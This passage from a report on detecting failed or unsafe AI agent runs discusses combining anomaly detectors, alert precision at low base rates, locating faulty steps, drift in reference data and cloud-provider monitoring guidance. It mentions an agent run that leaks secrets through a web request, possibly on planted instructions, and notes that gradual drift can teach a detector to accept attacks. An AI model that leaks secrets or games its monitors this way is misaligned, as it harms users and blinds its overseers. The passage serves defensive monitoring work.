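The views disagree sharply. For example, process 1 ranks first by network activity but 242nd by events. Adding the views' scores puts seven of the eight attacks in the top 31. Averaging their ranks puts four in the top 14 but the other four below 900th, mainly because a process missing from a view gets that view's worst rank.

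The network view alone would have found all eight attacks within 92 processes, compared with 115 for the sum. But only 92 processes in the recording used the network, and six of the attacks ranked among the last 21 of them. The network view helped because it separated out the processes that used the network, not because it measured how unusual their network activity was.

The sum benefits from the same fact, because a process gets an OC3 score for every view it appears in. Summing AVF scores reverses the ranking, because a missing view adds 0, the most unusual score possible. Harmless processes without network activity then look more suspicious than the attacks. On this recording, the sum has a ROC-AUC of 0.999 with OC3 and 0.002 with AVF.

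Berrada and Cheney also used *nDCG*, a measure that gives the most weight to attacks ranked near the top. An attack in place i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place and 0.15 for place 100. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1. The next table uses the geometric mean of a process's ranks in the four views. One very good rank lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average.

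| Recording | OC3, best view | OC3, sum | OC3, geometric mean | AVF, best view | AVF, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, first exercise | 0.709 | 0.756 | 0.398 | 0.604 | 0.665 |
| BSD, first | 0.465 | 0.755 | 0.677 | 0.514 | 0.639 |
| Linux, first | 0.498 | 0.555 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.430 |
| Android, first | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.850 | 0.563 |
| Windows, second exercise | 0.365 | 0.430 | 0.341 | 0.288 | 0.336 |
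| BSD, second | 0.515 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.340 | 0.464 |
| Linux, second | 0.429 | 0.545 | 0.629 | 0.429 | 0.390 |
| Android, second | 0.392 | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.440 |

The sum of OC3 scores beat the best single view on all eight recordings. The geometric mean did so on four recordings with OC3 and five with AVF. The best view is a demanding baseline because nobody could have picked it without labels. With OC3, the best view was the network view on four recordings, the program name on two, and events and the parent's name on one each. A combination that only matches the best view would still save the operator from picking a bad one.

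These results may not carry over to agent runs. Each recording has only 8 to 46 attack processes. Every sum also combines scores from one algorithm, and such scores are easier to add than scores from unrelated detectors.

### Average the scores or read the runs?

Averaging treats disagreement as noise. That makes sense for several fits of one detector with different random seeds, or for detectors that measure the same thing imperfectly. *Neighborhood Averaging for Improving Outlier Detectors* (2023) argues that averaging helps by smoothing out a weak detector and emphasising items on which the detectors agree.

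If the detectors look for different problems, their disagreement can show what each one misses. Failures that only the activation detector caught included calls that looked ordinary as text but contained invented details, such as the order number #W0000000. Failures that only the text detector caught included runs in which the agent immediately handed the customer to a human, leaving few activations to measure. Averaging the detectors' scores would hide which one flagged a run.

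In the customer-service runs, neither way of combining detectors clearly caught more failures than the text detector alone. At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, the equal-weight combination caught 63.2% of the failures and the text detector caught 62.5%. Flagging a run when either the text or the activation detector does would catch 75% of the failures (108 of 144), but could flag up to 20% of good runs. At a threshold that flags 20% of good runs, the text detector alone caught 78.5% of the failures. These false positive rates are rough because there were only 21 successful runs.

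The runs on which detectors disagree are therefore worth reading because the operator can learn from them, not because they are more likely to be bad. If detectors A and B each flag 50 runs and 17 are on both lists, A alone flagged 33 and B alone flagged 33. The operator can review a random sample from each of the three groups and compare how many problems they contain. If the runs flagged only by A are mostly harmless, A adds little to B. If many of them are bad in a way that B never catches, the operator should keep A's list separate, because averaging could push those runs out of the top 50.

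## What can a reviewer do with a flagged run?

Whichever detectors an operator chooses, a reviewer gets a list of flagged runs. The list's usefulness depends first on its precision.

### How often is an alert right?

Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are bad. Then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

An alert multiplies the odds that a run is bad by r/f. If those odds start out very low, they can stay low even when r/f is large.

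*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to computer intrusions. Suppose a small office network logs 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to intrusions. A detector that catches both and flags one in 100,000 harmless events raises about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 102 alarms a day, and precision drops from 67% to 2%.

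Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Bad agent runs are probably more common than intrusive events in a log, but the same problem arises. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector, which uses activations, text and tool errors, finds 63.2% of failures when it flags 10% of good runs. In their test, 98% of its alerts were right, but 87% of the runs had failed. They calculated that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. The next table adds a lower base rate and the published rates for Skynet, which found 89% of bad runs and flagged 0.89% of good ones.

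| Detector | r/f | Precision if 5% of runs are bad | If 1% are bad | If 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector, flagging 10% of good runs | 6.3 | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Combined detector, flagging 5% of good runs | 11.5 | 38% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Skynet | 100 | 84% | 50% | 9% |

Skynet's row is probably optimistic, because its good and bad test runs came from different data sets.

### Block the run or read it?

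If one run in 1,000 is bad, Skynet, the most favourable detector in the table, would flag 89 of the 100 bad runs among 100,000, along with 889 good ones. If every alert stopped the agent, the operator would interrupt about ten good runs for each bad one.

Interrupting a flagged run is worthwhile only if a bad run does at least ten times as much harm as an interruption. Leaked passwords may well do that much harm if the interruption only means asking a person to approve a web request. Cancelling the whole task on every alert is much harder to justify. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma for intrusion alerts, where acting on all of them is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless.

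Blocking a run also requires flagging it before it finishes. Naagarajan and Streif tested their detector on complete runs, and its recall on unfinished ones may be lower.

A detector with 9% precision is much more useful for choosing which runs to read than for replacing the reviewer. On average, a reviewer has to read about 11 of Skynet's alerts to find a bad run, compared with 1,000 runs picked at random. Naagarajan and Streif reach the same conclusion about their own detector, recommending that it rank runs for human review. They suggest choosing the threshold based on how many alerts the reviewers can handle.

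Reviewers also need to keep sampling unflagged runs, because a detector can miss bad runs and still look accurate. When 99.9% of runs are good, a detector that never flags anything is correct on 99.9% of the runs it passes.

Naagarajan and Streif also warn that an operator could use a lightweight detector to find failed runs and quietly delete them. They recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail, so that anyone who removes or filters them leaves a record.

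### Can a detector name the faulty step?

A reviewer with a run of 200 steps wants to know where to start reading. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built OAT for this purpose in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. OAT is a one-class method that learns from successful runs, then scores each step of a run already known to have failed.

A language model first processes the text of the run. OAT averages the model's activations over each step and compresses the result to 64 numbers, hₜ. The run becomes a path of points that starts at the point for the user's request. OAT learns to reconstruct the paths of successful runs with a *neural controlled differential equation*, in which a neural network f determines how a hidden state z changes along the path:

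z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v).

Here u goes from 0 at the request to 1 at the last step, and X is a smooth curve through the observed points. If z depended only on where it started, each request would have just one expected path, although an agent can often succeed in several ways. Letting X drive the changes in z allows OAT to follow different successful paths. At each step, OAT converts z into a reconstructed point ĥₜ, and the score of the step is the reconstruction error

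eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖².

OAT then flags either the three steps with the highest scores or every step that scores above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that a fifth of the steps in held-out successful runs exceed it.

The researchers trained OAT on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and tested it on 88 failed runs whose faulty steps they had marked by hand. They also tested it on 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection with the earliest decisive error marked in each run. The F1 scores in the table use OAT's threshold.

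| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | ROC-AUC, MCP-Atlas | ROC-AUC, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5, asked to find the faulty steps | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | not tested |
| OAT | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.758 |

Yeh and colleagues emphasise OAT's lead over language models, but GPT-5 had a lower F1 on MCP-Atlas than random guessing. The isolation forest scored each step separately, without using the path, and came within 0.024 of OAT's F1. So most of OAT's lead over GPT-5 on this measure doesn't depend on modelling the path.

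On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the marked step in 45% of runs. Three random steps would include it in about 41%, based on the 13.7% accuracy of a single random guess. That accuracy may have been high by luck, though. Naagarajan and Streif calculated chance levels from the lengths of the same runs, and these average 9.5%, which would give 29% for three steps.

OAT's ROC-AUC of 0.758 is better evidence that it learned something. Marked errors tend to come fairly early in these runs, but ranking the steps from first to last would give a ROC-AUC of only about 0.60.

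OAT assumes that the run has failed, but a detector can also flag good runs. If OAT is given run N by mistake, it still names three of its five steps, or about one if it uses the threshold. When nine out of ten flagged runs are good, most of the steps OAT names will belong to good runs. A reviewer also can't use OAT to intervene while the agent is working, because u depends on the run's final length.

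The step that OAT flags may be a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one example, it correctly flagged both an invented fact at step 7 and the resulting error at step 9. In other cases, it missed the original mistake but flagged the steps where the agent described the failure. *AgenTracer* (2025), which describes a language model trained to trace failures, also warns that errors often start early and stay hidden behind outputs that look correct. It makes sense to read the steps before a flagged step as well as the step itself.

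### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif compared methods for locating faults against a baseline that always picks the last step. On three sets of customer-service failures, mostly cases where the agent gave up, the baseline was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Picking the step with the most unusual activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time.

The rule does well because of how the labels define the faulty step. When an agent hands the customer to a human without changing a booking, no wrong action ruined the task, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up. That is usually the end of the run.

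To find failures with a point of no return, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run up to every step and then applied the actions that would have completed the task correctly. A step was decisive if those actions still worked before it but not after it. This confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule based only on position identified the decisive step 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). Random guessing did so well because many of these runs were very short.

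Replay confirmed a step with no way back in 87% of failures for one agent handling telecom requests and 8% for a coding agent. For the coding agent, replay checked whether the known repair still made the tests pass. When the check only required that the repair could still be applied to the code, the share rose to 52%.

Replay can also miss the step that matters most. In run U, the agent sent out secrets in a web request but never edited the file, so the correct edit would still fix the bug at the end of the run. Replaying the project would therefore find no decisive step, even though the request can't be undone.

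Where errors tend to come early, a method needs to beat rules that always name an early step, as well as the last-step rule. On the part of Who&When with automatically generated teams of agents, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, and always naming the second is right 26% of the time. Some published methods clearly beat both. RAFFLES, which uses language models to reason about faults, was right 52% of the time, and *AgenTracer*'s model was right 43% of the time when given the correct answer to the task. Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with naming a random step and with always naming the first, but not with always naming the second or last.

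A flagged run may have no single step at fault. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent traces in which people marked the errors, 81% of the traces contain more than one error, and the average is four. An operator who wants a method to identify the faulty step must first specify whether that means the earliest mistake, the step after which the run could no longer succeed, or the step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told a language model that the label for an unfinished task marked the step where the agent gave up, its accuracy on one set of runs rose from 41% to 85%.

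### When normal behaviour changes

A detector that has good precision today may lose it as agents and their work change. Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes a web request in 1% of its runs in January, and the share rises by two percentage points every month. A detector that compares each month with the previous one always finds a difference of two points, while one that keeps January as its reference finds a difference of 24 points by the following January.

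Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated such a drift in an agent that chooses among six tools. After 50 steps, the share of its choices that were safe tools fell gradually from 75% towards 15%. One detector compared the agent's recent mix of tools with a reference that kept updating from the agent's own history. The detector's score was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tools in common. The score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by step 299, even though the drift continued. Fernandez attributes the fall to the reference absorbing the new behaviour.

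This is a single simulated run of 300 steps, and the detector used windows of only 30 steps, so part of the fall may be noise. Fernandez's alternative, a score with a fixed reference, rose only from 0.15 in the first 50 steps to 0.22 in the last 50. That score also includes the riskiness of the tools and how far the agent delegates work, so its values aren't comparable with the updating detector's.

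An attacker could cause such a drift deliberately. Axelsson lists this as a known weakness of anomaly detection, since an intruder may gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

A fixed reference avoids this problem but becomes outdated when the operator changes the model or tools. It also can't show whether a change is bad. If users start asking for a different kind of work, the anomaly score rises just as it would if the agent were going wrong.

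Building a new reference set may not take many runs. When Naagarajan and Streif cut the reference set for their activation detector from 21 successful runs to five, its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. When they mixed in failed runs until these made up 30% of the reference set, the activation detector's ROC-AUC barely changed (from 0.842 to 0.849), but the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that the activation detector's reference is built from steps, and most steps in a failed run still look normal. The text detector has one point per run, so every failed run shifts the average. Most of these failures involved agents giving up, so the result doesn't show that either detector would tolerate a reference set containing attacks like U.

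An operator can limit both problems by keeping the reference fixed between known changes and building a new one from screened runs after each change. Before discarding the old reference, the operator can score recent good runs against it to see how far normal behaviour has shifted. Someone then has to decide whether that shift was intended.

### What Google and AWS document

Cloud providers now offer tools for monitoring agents. The descriptions below are the companies' own claims, and neither document gives recall, precision or a false positive rate.

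Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses logs and traces separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Operators have to request access. The service has three layers:

- Statistical and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
- A further analysis judges the flagged sessions and explains each verdict in ordinary language.
- A detailed analysis examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

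It looks for threats such as tool misuse, privilege abuse, agents that abandon their role, endless loops and runaway resource use. Run U would count as tool misuse if the agent was following planted instructions, and a longer version of run L would count as both an endless loop and runaway resource use.

Using several layers can make alerts much more precise. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad and the first layer has Skynet's published rates. Out of 100,000 runs, it passes on 89 bad ones and 889 good ones. If the second layer keeps 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones (both invented rates), 80 bad and 44 good runs remain, and precision rises from 9% to about 64%. The second layer can't recover the 11 bad runs that the first layer missed.

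AWS's guidance on monitoring teams of agents, *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, recommends recording which agents communicate, how often they exchange messages, how quickly they respond and how often each pair produces errors. Operators use data from normal operation as a baseline for automatic alerts, and compare the actual connections between agents with the documented ones.

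This approach detects changes across many runs. A single run like U would barely affect the average rates, though it might trigger an alert if it contacted an unexpected agent or service. A rise in retries across hundreds of runs would be much easier to detect.

AWS warns that detection without established baselines leads to too many false alarms or missed problems, but its guidance doesn't specify when to renew a baseline. AWS also recommends writing down in advance how to investigate an alert, whom to involve and how to fix the problem.
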